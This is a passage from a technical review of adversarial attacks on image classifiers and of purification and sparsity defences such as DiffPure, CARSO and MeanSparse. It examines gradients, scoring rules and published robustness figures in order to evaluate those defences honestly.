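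DiffAttack, by Kang, Song and Li, reached almost the same figure for DiffPure, 46.88%, by changing the loss while still using adjoint gradients. The new loss rewards changes that fool the classifier and changes that push the partly denoised pictures off course at many points in the chain. Later tests with exact gradients did about as well with an ordinary loss, although DiffAttack's result had suggested that attacks on purifiers need special losses.

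### When one picture has many answers

The early tests purified the final altered picture once and checked its label. Suppose the system mislabels a certain altered picture with probability 0.2. A test that purifies it once will usually count it as robust. An attacker who can submit it ten times succeeds with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If the system instead purifies the picture eleven times and returns the majority label (treating all wrong labels as one), it errs only when six or more purifications fail, which has a probability of 0.012. The attack success rate for the same purifier and adversarial example can therefore be 20%, 89% or about 1%.

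Majority voting helps the attacker once a single run is wrong more than half the time. If each run errs with probability 0.6, a majority vote over eleven runs errs with probability 0.75. When single-run errors are rarer, voting reduces the risk from resubmission but doesn't remove it. If each majority vote errs with probability 0.012 and the system draws new noise every time, an attacker who submits the same picture 100 times has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Storing the answer for each picture would stop exact repeats, but the attacker could change one pixel by one brightness step and get a new draw.

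In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) account for an attacker who can resubmit a picture. They purify the altered picture ten times at every step of the attack and count a success if any purification leads to a wrong label. Their example is a login system that blocks a user after ten attempts. Under this rule, with a larger classifier than in the earlier tests (WideResNet-70-16), DiffPure's accuracy was 22.66% against their attack, compared with 33.79% against DiffAttack and 36.91% against plain PGD.

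DiffHammer assumes that only some of the purifier's random paths are vulnerable to a given change to the input, and that gradients from the other paths mislead the attacker. It therefore concentrates on the vulnerable paths. This suits an attacker who needs only one failure in ten runs, but not one who has to change the result of a majority vote.

### Mistakes in supposedly exact gradients

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) checked earlier attempts at checkpointing and found that small programming errors had made the gradients wrong. In DiffHammer's code, the forward pass used small denoising steps, but the backward pass took steps twice as large and applied them to images saved during the forward pass. The resulting gradient was not correct for a purifier with either step size.

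Rounding caused another error. A widely used program for solving these equations stores time in a different number format from the one a checkpointing program would naturally use, so the times of the rerun steps drift slightly from the originals. On one CIFAR-10 picture, the error in the gradient passed 90% of the gradient's length after 30 steps and reached 100% after 100 steps, DiffPure's usual setting. A tester can catch such mistakes by checking that every rerun picture exactly matches the saved one.

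The number of gradients averaged also matters. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient for one picture 20 times and measured how much the results differed. The spread fell quickly as they averaged more runs and levelled off at about 64. Most earlier tests had averaged 10 or 20 runs.

To isolate the effect of the gradients, they returned to the old rule of purifying the final picture only once. With the smaller classifier (WideResNet-28-10), 128 gradients per step and only 10 attack steps, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 48.05%. Yiming Liu and colleagues, who also used checkpointing, had measured 62.11% under the same rule. The two results show that a paper can report "exact" gradients and still overstate a defence's accuracy by 14 points.

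The 48.05% is close to what Lee and Kim found with surrogate gradients, so approximate gradients may be good enough when memory or time is short. Kassis and colleagues also compared surrogate and exact gradients under a majority vote of ten. Accuracy was 43.75% with surrogate gradients and 39.45% with exact ones, a difference of 11 pictures out of 256. Exact gradients have a clear advantage over the adjoint method and a modest one over the surrogate process.

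### Any failure against majority vote

Kassis and colleagues then applied different scoring rules to the same defence. They tested DiffPure and the guided purifier GDMP on 256 CIFAR-10 pictures, using the larger classifier. They ran AutoAttack's gradient method for up to 100 steps and stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded.

| Purifications per check | DiffPure, any failure counts | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any failure counts | GDMP, majority |
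|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

With 128 purifications, DiffPure keeps 17.58% or 47.72% accuracy, depending only on the scoring rule. The right rule depends on the system. The any-failure rule roughly fits a spam filter that labels each message from a single purification and lets anyone resend a message as often as they like. If a system takes a vote over several purifications, the test should score the result of that vote.

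The any-failure figures include failures that have little to do with the attack. The test checks ten new purifications at every step, so a picture must pass 1,000 of them to survive all 100 steps. If purification caused an unaltered picture to be misclassified just 1% of the time, that picture would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 purifications. Kassis and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 89.06% alongside these scores, but they measured it with a single purification. A fair comparison would also purify each unaltered picture 1,000 times and count any misclassification as a failure.

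Stopping at the first success also affects the majority-vote scores. An image that is misclassified slightly less than half the time will sometimes lose a majority vote over ten purifications by chance, and the attack gets up to 100 such votes. Chance losses are much rarer with 128 purifications, which may partly explain why accuracy rose from 39.45% to 47.72% even though the attack had better gradients.

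After Kassis and colleagues repaired the gradients in DiffHammer and DiffAttack, robust accuracy under the any-failure rule with ten purifications was 10.16% against DiffHammer and 15.63% against DiffAttack, compared with 17.19% against the ordinary attack. DiffHammer's advantage over the ordinary attack may be real, because it amounts to 18 pictures out of 256 and DiffHammer was built for this rule, but Kassis and colleagues attribute the differences to noise. Under majority voting, the three attacks were within three pictures of one another on DiffPure, while DiffHammer did clearly worse than the other two on GDMP.

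Purifying many copies of a picture for a vote takes less time than purifying them one by one, because a graphics card can process them at once. For one CIFAR-10 picture, purifying one copy took 5.29 seconds, ten copies took 6.54 seconds and 128 copies took 26.53 seconds. For an ImageNet picture, one copy took about 7 seconds and eight copies, the most that fitted on the card, took about 25. Even purifying a single copy is too slow for many uses.

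Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why diffusion purifiers fail, which expresses the gradient of the expected error as a change in the distribution of purified pictures. They conclude that an ordinary gradient attack acts on the diffusion model more than on the classifier, making the diffusion model produce pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This description is useful, but the theorem doesn't establish how much an attacker can achieve within a given budget, so it is compatible with the 47.72% that survived.

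### A smooth attack on the vote

Kassis and colleagues dropped the limit on pixel changes in order to defeat majority voting. They reasoned that smooth changes spread over many pixels would survive more of the purifier's random paths than changes that differ sharply from one pixel to the next, which the purifier's noise easily hides.

Their attack passes the picture through a chain of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack learns separate weights for every pixel, along with a direct change to the picture. For CIFAR-10 it uses four filters covering areas from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels. To keep the result similar to the original, the attack uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two pictures through the internal values of a trained network. It discards any picture whose distance exceeds 0.05.

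On CIFAR-10, with a majority vote over 128 purified copies, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one. GDMP's accuracy fell to 0% and 0.39%, respectively. On ImageNet, with votes over eight copies, no combination of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.39% accuracy.

These results matter to anyone who chose a purifier because it makes no assumption about the kind of attack. They don't refute a claim about changes of at most 8/255, because the attack may change a pixel by more than that. Earlier work supports the 0.05 limit as a threshold for changes that people don't notice. Kassis and colleagues show sample pictures but didn't run a new study with human viewers.

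### Scoring with fresh purifications

Du and colleagues run the attack first and evaluate its result separately. The attack continues past any chance misclassification and saves its final altered picture or, in the adaptive version, the one with the highest loss. They then purify the saved picture 50 times with fresh noise and average the classifier's scores to get a label. This measures the error of the averaged system and excludes chance misclassifications during the attack.

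Researchers repeated an attack on DiffPure three times with the same 60 pictures to check how much the number of purifications matters. Accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with a single purification, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% with 50. A developer who scored each picture on a single purification could have reported a ten-point improvement that came entirely from random variation.

The main tests used 510 CIFAR-10 images, the smaller classifier, exact gradients averaged over 20 runs, and 100 attack steps at 8/255. Every column of the table except the last gives results for AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD. The continuous model is DiffPure, and the discrete one uses the step-by-step DDPM process.

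| Purifier | Clean, 50 purifications | Attacked, 1 purification | Attacked, 50 purifications | BPDA, 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 93.33% | 45.69% | 42.75% | 86.08% |
| Discrete diffusion | 92.94% | 40.20% | 35.29% | 76.47% |
| Energy-based, smooth version | 85.69% | 7.84% | 6.08% | 49.80% |

Averaging lowered accuracy under these attacks because the classifier mislabelled many altered pictures more than half the time, and averaging made those errors consistent. Under a weaker attack, PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5, averaging raised DiffPure's accuracy from 70.00% with one purification to 77.65% with 50.

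Du and colleagues also ran DiffAttack's code and scored its pictures with their own method. DiffPure's accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with 50, compared with the published 46.88%. They attribute much of this kind of difference to tests that count the first failure during the search. When they scored pictures made with adjoint gradients, DiffPure's accuracy on 100 pictures was 91.67%, almost the same as its clean accuracy.

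The comparison with the surrogate process is less clear. The surrogate attack left accuracy at 50.59%, about eight points higher than the exact gradients did, but clean accuracy in that test was only 87.06% because the shorter purifier was also part of the defence. The surrogate attack took 4 minutes per picture, the exact-gradient attack took 18, and the adjoint method, which was the weakest attack, took 23.

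On 100 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a larger classifier. Its developers had reported 40.93% and 44.39%, respectively.

Protection also depends on the diffusion model's training data. On CIFAR-10, a discrete purifier trained on photographs of food had a robustness of only 7.65% over 50 purifications, while one trained on CINIC-10, a larger set that includes CIFAR-10 pictures, had 37.89%. A developer who uses a ready-made diffusion model on other kinds of pictures can't assume that the published robustness carries over.

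### When an exact gradient is still useless

The 6.08% for the energy-based purifier comes from a version that Du and colleagues trained themselves. The original, by Hill and colleagues, kept 54.90% under BPDA. The two versions differ in their activation function. The original uses a leaky ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines meeting at a corner, while Du and colleagues used a version with the corner rounded off.

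This matters because each Langevin step already contains the gradient of the energy. For a step of size h, the derivative is

I − h · H

where I stands for passing the change through untouched and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. An energy network built from straight-line pieces has H = 0 almost everywhere. The derivative of each step is then I, and so is the product over 1,500 steps. The exact gradient is the same as the one BPDA gives by ignoring the purifier.

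Checkpointing therefore gains nothing on the original purifier. The purifier does respond to the picture, but only at the corners, where the slope of the energy jumps. The smooth version has a usable H, and its accuracy fell from 49.80% under BPDA to 6.08% with exact gradients.

When Du and colleagues repeated the BPDA test, the original kept 53.5% accuracy, much like the smooth version. The original is probably just as weak, but nobody has shown this directly. A tester could check this by using the original in the forward pass and the smooth energy in the backward pass, or by making adversarial examples on the smooth version and trying them on the original.

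### Which figures can be compared

All the results below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The small classifier is WideResNet-28-10 and the large one WideResNet-70-16.

| Test | Gradient | Classifier | Scoring | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers | Adjoint | Small | 1 purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | Small | 1 purification | 46.84% |
| DiffAttack | Adjoint, with extra losses | Small | 1 purification | 46.88% |
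| DiffHammer | Mismatched surrogate | Large | Any of 10, at every step | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Small | 1 purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Large | Any of 10, at every step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Large | Majority of 128 | 47.72% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Small | Average of 50 | 42.75% |

The 17.19% and the 47.72% in the table describe the same purifier and classifier, so the table does not show a steady fall from 70.64% to 17.19% followed by a recovery. The tests also used different samples of 256 to 512 pictures, so chance alone can shift a result by several points.

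The last two rows come from separate groups and agree fairly well. Lee and Kim found that the larger classifier raised DiffPure's accuracy by about four points, which would account for most of the gap between 42.75% and 47.72%. DiffPure with an ordinary classifier therefore seems to keep 40% to 50% accuracy under the best norm-bounded attacks so far, if the system combines many purifications. That is about the same as the 2017 adversarially trained network and well below newer ones. Accuracy is much lower if the system purifies once and the attacker can try repeatedly.

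### How much of the protection is luck

Fixing a purifier's random draws shows how robust it is without unpredictable noise. When Hoang and colleagues did this in their tests for PurSAMERE, two variants of DiffPure kept only 16.8% and 4.98% robust accuracy. This agrees with Liu and Wei's results for an attacker who knows every draw. More than half of DiffPure's measured robustness seems to come from noise that the attacker can't predict.

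Unpredictable noise is a legitimate defence, but it protects only to the extent that different draws lead to different results. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found that random preprocessing protects a classifier less as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the randomness. This limits the defence, because developers want that insensitivity. Without it, the system also mislabels ordinary pictures at random. In Du and colleagues' tests, the smooth energy-based purifier scored 72.16% on unaltered pictures with one purification and 85.69% with 50, so the noise alone had lowered its accuracy by more than 13 points.

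### Side routes from the input to the label

When a purifier uses the incoming picture to guide its output, the picture affects the label both through the chain of denoising steps and through the guidance at every step. Ordinary checkpointing computes the gradient only through the chain. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which common software leaves out unless the programmer asks for them. In a test on one picture purified with GDMP, Kassis and colleagues found that after 36 steps the error from ignoring the guidance was more than 10,000 times the size of the true gradient.

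MimicDiffusion depends entirely on this route because it starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as a guide. A test that ignores the guidance therefore has no useful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the small classifier. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing route, its accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 and 2.73% when any failure counted. These results were worse than DiffPure's, although MimicDiffusion had looked far better in earlier tests.

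The three purifiers from 2026 need the same checks. For NADD, an exact gradient has to pass through the target image as well as the denoising steps. PurSAMERE and AMRM-Pure both optimise the input. If they use gradients to do this, backpropagating through the search requires second derivatives, which could vanish with a piecewise-linear activation function. PurSAMERE's noise is fixed, so a single purification is enough to score it. A high score for any of these designs means little if the attack left out one of these gradient paths or used only BPDA.

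A purifier can also rebuild a picture by compressing it into a small file with a learned compressor and then decoding it. The decoder sometimes adds realistic detail that the file doesn't contain. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) built adaptive attacks on several such purifiers and found that the ones with realistic reconstructions were much harder to break. They argue that masked gradients don't explain the difference. This is an interesting lead, but the evidence is that these attacks failed, and stronger ones might succeed. DiffPure's outputs are realistic too, and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points when other researchers attacked it with better gradients.

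## Adding purification or sparsity to an adversarially trained classifier

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with an ordinary classifier keeps 40% to 50% accuracy, while the best adversarially trained networks keep more than 70% without a purifier. Developers hope to add the two gains together. If a purifier shrank an attacker's change to 23% of its size, as Liu and Wei's did with small random changes, a classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255 would withstand about 35/255 with the purifier in front of it.

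An attacker looks for the changes that the purifier shrinks least, or even enlarges. Adversarial training also protects a classifier only on pictures close to natural ones, and a purifier can move a picture further from them than the training attack did. Sabre had an adversarially trained classifier behind its purifier, and its accuracy under attack still fell to 0%.

### How an added part can spoil the training

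A developer can add purification or sparsity to a trained network or train the network with it in place. Training with it in place is riskier, because it can also weaken the attack used to generate the training examples.

Suppose the worst change to a picture cuts the probability of the true label to 0.05, but the added purifier or sparse layer hides the gradient, so the training attack finds only a change that cuts it to 0.9. With cross-entropy loss, the push on the true label's score is 1 minus the label's probability. The training step therefore has a push of 0.1 instead of 0.95, and it corrects the network's response to the weaker change instead of the worst one. The network then looks robust if the developer tests it with the same weak attack.

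ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, combines a purifier with adversarial training. The purifier deletes pixels at random and fills the gaps by matrix estimation. It treats the image as a table of numbers and looks for a low-rank table, one built from a few row and column patterns, that fits the remaining pixels. Natural images are roughly low-rank, so the reconstruction is meant to keep the image and remove the adversarial perturbation.

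Filling in missing values by assuming low rank can amplify an attacker's change. In a 2 × 2 table of rank one, each row is a multiple of the other. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second begins with 2, the missing value must be 4. If an attacker lowers the 1 to 0.8, the missing value becomes 5, so a change of 0.2 in the input changes the filled-in value by 1.

ME-Net deletes different pixels on every run, and its reconstruction step is difficult to differentiate through. The attack used in training has to handle both problems. Tramèr and colleagues found that ME-Net with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone. The same was true of k-winners-take-all.

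### What adversarial training reaches alone

Any combined defence has to beat adversarial training alone, which has improved greatly since 2017. In early April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for l∞ changes of 8/255 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04% robust accuracy.

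Much of the recent progress came with synthetic training pictures, of which Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million synthetic pictures kept 60.73% accuracy under attack, and one trained with 20 million kept 67.31%, although the training methods also differed. The second network's synthetic pictures came from a diffusion model. DiffPure, which runs a diffusion model on every incoming picture, kept 42.75% with a classifier of the same design in Du and colleagues' tests. On this evidence, a diffusion model is more useful for making training data than for purifying inputs. Using it only for training also adds no time to classification.

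### CARSO: rebuilding the picture from the classifier's own signals

*Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023) introduces CARSO, which adds a VAE purifier to a finished adversarially trained classifier. The purifier never receives the picture itself. It works from the values that the classifier computes internally while processing the picture:

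1. The classifier processes the incoming picture, and the system records the outputs of 26 of its layers.
2. Small networks compress this record into 512 numbers for CIFAR-10.
3. The purifier draws eight random codes from a normal distribution. Its decoder combines each code with the 512 numbers and produces a picture.
4. The same classifier scores all eight pictures.
5. The system combines the eight sets of scores into one label.

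The purifier is a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder both receive extra information, in this case the compressed record. During training, the classifier processes a mixture of clean and altered pictures, and the VAE learns to produce the clean version of each. After training, the developers discard the part of the encoder that takes in pictures.

One argument is that an attack starts small and grows from layer to layer, so a record of the layers' activations should describe it better than the image does. The classifier computes these activations from the image, so they can't contain information that the image lacks, but they may make the useful information easier to extract.

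The training attacks target the classifier alone, never the classifier and purifier together. The earlier denoiser HGD failed because of the same gap.

The rule for combining the scores is unusual. Let l be the classifier's score for label i on reconstruction a. CARSO computes

Pᵢ = (1/Z) · exp( Σₐ exp(lᵢₐ) )

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three reconstructions and two labels. The true label scores 5, 5 and −20, and the wrong one 2, 2 and 3. Averaging the scores gives −3.3 against 2.3, so the wrong label wins because of one terrible score. CARSO's sums of exponentials are about 297 and 35, so the true label wins. A very low score can't do much damage, because its exponential never falls below zero.

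One very high score can decide the result because CARSO sums the exponentials of the scores. If the true label scores 5, 5 and 4 and the wrong one 2, 2 and 7, averaging picks the true label, but CARSO's sums are about 351 and 1,111. CARSO therefore picks the wrong label, even though the true label scores higher in two of the three cases. The normalising constant Z is the same for every label, so it cannot change which label wins, although the developers argue that it limits the influence of a very high score.

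### CARSO's results and how far to trust them

The developers attacked the whole system with the version of AutoAttack for random defences, which uses two losses, 100 steps and 20 gradients per step. They attacked the classifier alone with standard AutoAttack. The perturbation budget was 8/255 throughout. TinyImageNet-200 is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Clean, classifier alone | Clean, CARSO | Robust, classifier alone | Robust, CARSO |
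|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 86.86% | 67.73% | 76.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 68.06% | 39.18% | 66.65% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 65.19% | 56.32% | 31.30% | 53.56% |

CARSO also improved weaker base networks on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy under attack from 60.75% to 70.70% for one and from 62.80% to 73.35% for another. The main CIFAR-10 model kept 76.89% accuracy against PGD with 200 steps and averaged gradients, slightly more than against AutoAttack. At a budget of 0.95, accuracy fell below chance on all three datasets, which the developers took as evidence against gradient masking. This is weak evidence that the gradient is useful within 8/255 of a clean image, because a random starting point at a budget of 0.95 already destroys most of the image.

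The CIFAR-100 result is hard to believe. The attack lowers the accuracy of the classifier alone by almost 35 points, but lowers CARSO's by only 1.4. When the developers tried a majority vote over the eight reconstructions, accuracy under attack was 66.98%, only a third of a point above CARSO's own figure. They rejected the majority-vote result as unreliable because more than 99% of the gradients were zero or invalid.

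On CIFAR-10, almost all the robustness depends on the combining rule. When the developers averaged the scores instead, clean accuracy barely changed, at 86.88%, but robust accuracy was 0.86%. Averaging the probabilities gave a robust accuracy of 0.92%. All three versions used the same purifier and classifier, so the purifier evidently does not remove the attack.

The developers' explanation is that an attacker can distort an average by ruining a few of the eight reconstructions. Attacks on the average may work that way, but all eight reconstructions depend on the same 512 numbers, so an attacker who changes the picture changes those numbers for all of them at once.

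The rule may also hide the gradient. If the true label scores 5 on every reconstruction and the nearest wrong label scores 2, the rule's sums over eight reconstructions are about 1,187 and 59. The wrong label's probability is about e^(−1,128), which a computer rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is also zero. AutoAttack's built-in checks found no such problem, so CARSO's real scores may be less extreme, and the ratio loss may be less affected.

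A tester could settle this by attacking the logarithm of each sum:

Tᵢ = log( Σₐ exp(lᵢₐ) )

Taking a logarithm never changes which of two positive numbers is larger, so T gives the same label as CARSO's rule on every picture. In the example, the values are 7.1 and 4.1, which give cross-entropy a usable gradient. Another test, which takes even less compute, is to make adversarial examples against the version that averages scores and run them through the real one. The developers attacked each version separately, so their comparison can't show whether CARSO's rule is better or only makes adversarial examples harder to find.

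Another of their experiments adds to the doubt. When they trained the classifier only on clean pictures, CARSO still kept 70.70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.4 points below its clean accuracy of 73.14%. On its own, such a classifier has no robust accuracy under this attack. If the 70.70% were right, a small VAE would have made an undefended network more robust than any diffusion purifier in the developers' comparison, and adversarial training would be almost unnecessary. Robust accuracy was higher still, at 79.75%, when only the copy of the classifier that supplies the internal record had no adversarial training, even though that copy should be the easiest part of the system to manipulate.

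CARSO's accuracy might still stay close to 76% under an attack on T. Until an independent tester tries such an attack, the claimed 8.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 applies only to one attack, which may be poorly suited to testing the system.

### MeanSparse: removing small variations around the mean

MeanSparse changes a network's activations instead of its input. Its developers observed that small variations around a channel's average value contribute little to clean accuracy but carry much of the attacker's change. After adversarial training, they measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel and insert this operation:

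output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and a otherwise

Here a is an activation, and α sets how wide a band to flatten. The result is sparse in the sense that many activations exactly equal their mean, rather than zero. If a channel's values are normally distributed and α is 0.25, about 20% of them become equal to the mean.

If a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, MeanSparse with α = 0.25 changes every value between 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.5. An attacker who moves a value from 0.47 to 0.53 therefore doesn't change the output. But moving a value from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the output from 0.50 to 0.56, three times as much as without MeanSparse. The gradient at 0.54 is zero, so it gives an ordinary attack no information about this jump.

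MeanSparse's jumps are much smaller than those of k-winners-take-all because it never moves an activation by more than α · σ. This limit explains why MeanSparse hardly affects clean accuracy. It also makes BPDA a natural attack, since the unchanged activation closely approximates MeanSparse's output.

The developers reported that MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, from 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100, and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 score would have put MeanSparse at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, but RobustBench ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it lists a lower figure for MeanSparse, from AutoAttack's two adaptive PGD attacks combined with BPDA.

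| Base network | Base, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the gain disappears and the network with MeanSparse scores slightly below its base. RobustBench marks some of its lower figures as coming from a defence's original evaluation. It doesn't mark these that way, so they probably come from someone other than MeanSparse's developers.

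The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that MeanSparse makes networks weaker, because the modified networks faced an additional attack designed for them, and extra attempts alone can lower a score by a few tenths of a point. The 2.1-point deficit on Peng and colleagues' network is harder to explain that way. Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ranking for an l2 budget of 0.5 also places MeanSparse just below the network it builds on, which is by Wang and colleagues.

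The 2.56-point ImageNet gain needs the same BPDA test, because BPDA lowered the AutoAttack scores in the table by 2.2 to 3.1 points. In an earlier version of the developers' results, the gain was only 0.08 points.

AutoAttack's automatic warning did not catch the problem. RobustBench flags the AutoAttack scores of k-winners-take-all as potentially unreliable, but not those of MeanSparse. A network whose gradients are wrong only in places can pass the standard checks and still get a score that is a point or two too high, which is enough to move a top entry into first place on this leaderboard.

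### Scaling activations, and pruning weights

A3 (Activation Amplification and Attenuation), a module from 2026, rescales activations instead of flattening them. It multiplies each activation by a factor that depends on a learned mask and the size of the original activations. Changing the sign switches the module from weakening the signals that an attack exploits to strengthening them. During training, the network runs in both modes, and extra loss terms use the worse predictions from the strengthening mode as examples of what to avoid.

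A3's developers report consistent gains across several network designs, datasets and training methods, while adding very few parameters. The scaling depends on the input image, so an attacker can influence it, and any attack used to test the defence has to include it. The extra loss terms might also improve the network by themselves, so training the same network with those terms and then removing the module would show how much the scaling contributes.

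Unlike sparse activations, sparse weights have fixed zeros, so the attacker still has an ordinary gradient. HYDRA, a method for pruning adversarially trained networks, has 57.14% robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard with a WideResNet-28-10. Unpruned networks of the same design reach 67.73% with newer training. RobustBench lists HYDRA as a compressed model, and saving memory is a better reason to use it than robustness.

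### Measuring the gain over the same base

A combined system gets most of its robustness from its base network, so its total score is a poor measure of the added component. A system with 70% robust accuracy may contain an excellent classifier and a useless purifier. The added component's contribution is better measured by the difference in robust accuracy between the full system and the same base network alone, with the full system tested against an attack adapted to that component.

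The easiest such attack is to make adversarial examples on the base network and pass them through the full system, which requires no new attack code. RobustBench records the results for SODEF, the defence that lets internal values settle towards a stable point. Adding SODEF seemed to raise the base network's accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28% under AutoAttack. When testers added examples made on the base network, accuracy fell to 64.20%, more than two points below the base network's own score.

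If the gain remains, the tester attacks the full system with BPDA, as in the MeanSparse test. If the system is random, the tester also averages gradients over several random draws and uses fresh draws for scoring. A picture counts as robust only if the system still classifies it correctly under all of these attacks. If the developer trained the network further after adding the purification or sparsity step, the base network should get the same extra training before the comparison.

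Differences in the attacks also limit any ranking of combinations against purifiers. These are CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| System | Clean | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | Standard AutoAttack |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | Adaptive PGD with BPDA |
| CARSO | 86.86% | 76.13% | AutoAttack for random defences, run by its developers |
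| Diffusion purifier by Lin and colleagues | 90.82% | 66.41% | PGD with averaged gradients, run by its developers |
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 42.75% | Exact gradients, 50 purifications, run by Du and colleagues |

The 73.71% is the most reliable of the high figures, because the network has no randomness and nothing that hides its gradient, and AutoAttack works well on such networks. Lin and colleagues' purifier had 78.12% accuracy when first tested with adjoint gradients, but lost almost 12 points when they retested it with a more suitable attack. CARSO is the only system in the table that scores higher than the adversarially trained network, but its 2.4-point lead depends on a combining rule that can't be trusted until it has been attacked through its logarithm.

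## Where purification holds: limited attackers and proven guarantees

Purifiers do badly against an attacker who knows the whole system and may change every value by up to 8/255. A developer can still make two narrower claims, that a purifier stops attackers who know less and that it provably withstands every change below a certain size.

### An attacker unaware of the purifier

Suppose a company downloads a public image classifier and puts a private purifier in front of it. An attacker can download the same classifier, compute adversarial examples on it and submit them to the company without knowing about the purifier. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez et al., 2025) calls this attacker "preprocessor-blind" and describes the case as closer to real attacks than the white-box one.

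Their purifier, FlowPure, learns how to move an altered picture x₀ to its clean version x₁. Training picks a point on the straight line between them,

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

and teaches a network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from xₜ and t. To purify a picture, the system starts at t = 0 and follows the predicted directions in small steps until t = 1. Collaert and colleagues trained one version on PGD examples and another on C&W examples, both made on the classifier alone. They varied the attack budget from zero upwards, so that the network would also learn to leave clean pictures alone.

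A third version never trains on adversarial examples. It learns the path from pure noise to natural pictures and works much like DiffPure. It mixes 85% of the incoming picture with 15% noise, then follows the path to a natural picture, adding fresh noise along the way.

These are their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over ten purifications for the two randomised systems. BPDA and DiffHammer are attacks that use knowledge of the purifier.

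| System | Clean | PGD, unaware | C&W, unaware | BPDA | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 95.81% | 0.04% | 0.00% | – | – |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.00% | 92.23% | 91.45% | 13.34% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, trained on C&W | 95.96% | 87.33% | 94.36% | 23.43% | 1.11% |
| FlowPure, trained on noise | 89.60% | 88.81% | 89.44% | 73.95% | 43.12% |
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 89.82% | 71.74% | 40.64% |

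The purifier trained on PGD does not reduce clean accuracy, and it keeps accuracy above 91% under both attacks when the attacker is unaware of it. Against an attacker who knows about it, accuracy falls to 1.17%.

The versions trained on attacks also depend on the defender guessing the attack correctly, which matters more on CIFAR-100. There, the version trained on C&W kept 75.51% accuracy under C&W but only 28.67% under PGD. The version trained on noise kept 59.57% under PGD, barely below its clean accuracy of 60.75%. Its protection doesn't depend on the attack, but its clean accuracy is 20 points below the 80.73% that the classifier scores alone.

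FlowPure's lead over DiffPure under DiffHammer is small. It comes from three runs on 512 images, with standard deviations of about 1.4 points. DiffHammer also used gradients from a shortened purifier, so a better attack could lower both defences' scores.

An attacker unaware of the purifier can gain more from its randomness than from the attack. Collaert and colleagues purified each picture ten times and counted it as wrong if any of the ten attempts failed. By this measure, DiffPure scored 73.69% on unaltered pictures and 72.25% on PGD examples, so someone who submits unaltered pictures ten times each will see at least one error on about a quarter of them.

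Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, ran a similar test on ImageNet. They attacked a ResNet-50 using AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, without differentiating through the purifier, and then purified the altered photographs. Their own purifier, EditorClean, adds some noise and then prompts a 12-billion-parameter image-editing model to reproduce the scene without it.

| System, 1,024 photographs | Clean | AutoAttack on the classifier alone |
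|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 64.4% | 63.2% |
| EditorClean | 69.0% | 65.6% |

DiffPure lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, and the attack reduced it by only another 1.2. Du and colleagues had measured 22% accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 at the same budget when they attacked it using exact gradients through the purifier. The 41-point difference is too large to be explained by their different sample of photographs.

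### Attackers with queries, training data or a stand-in

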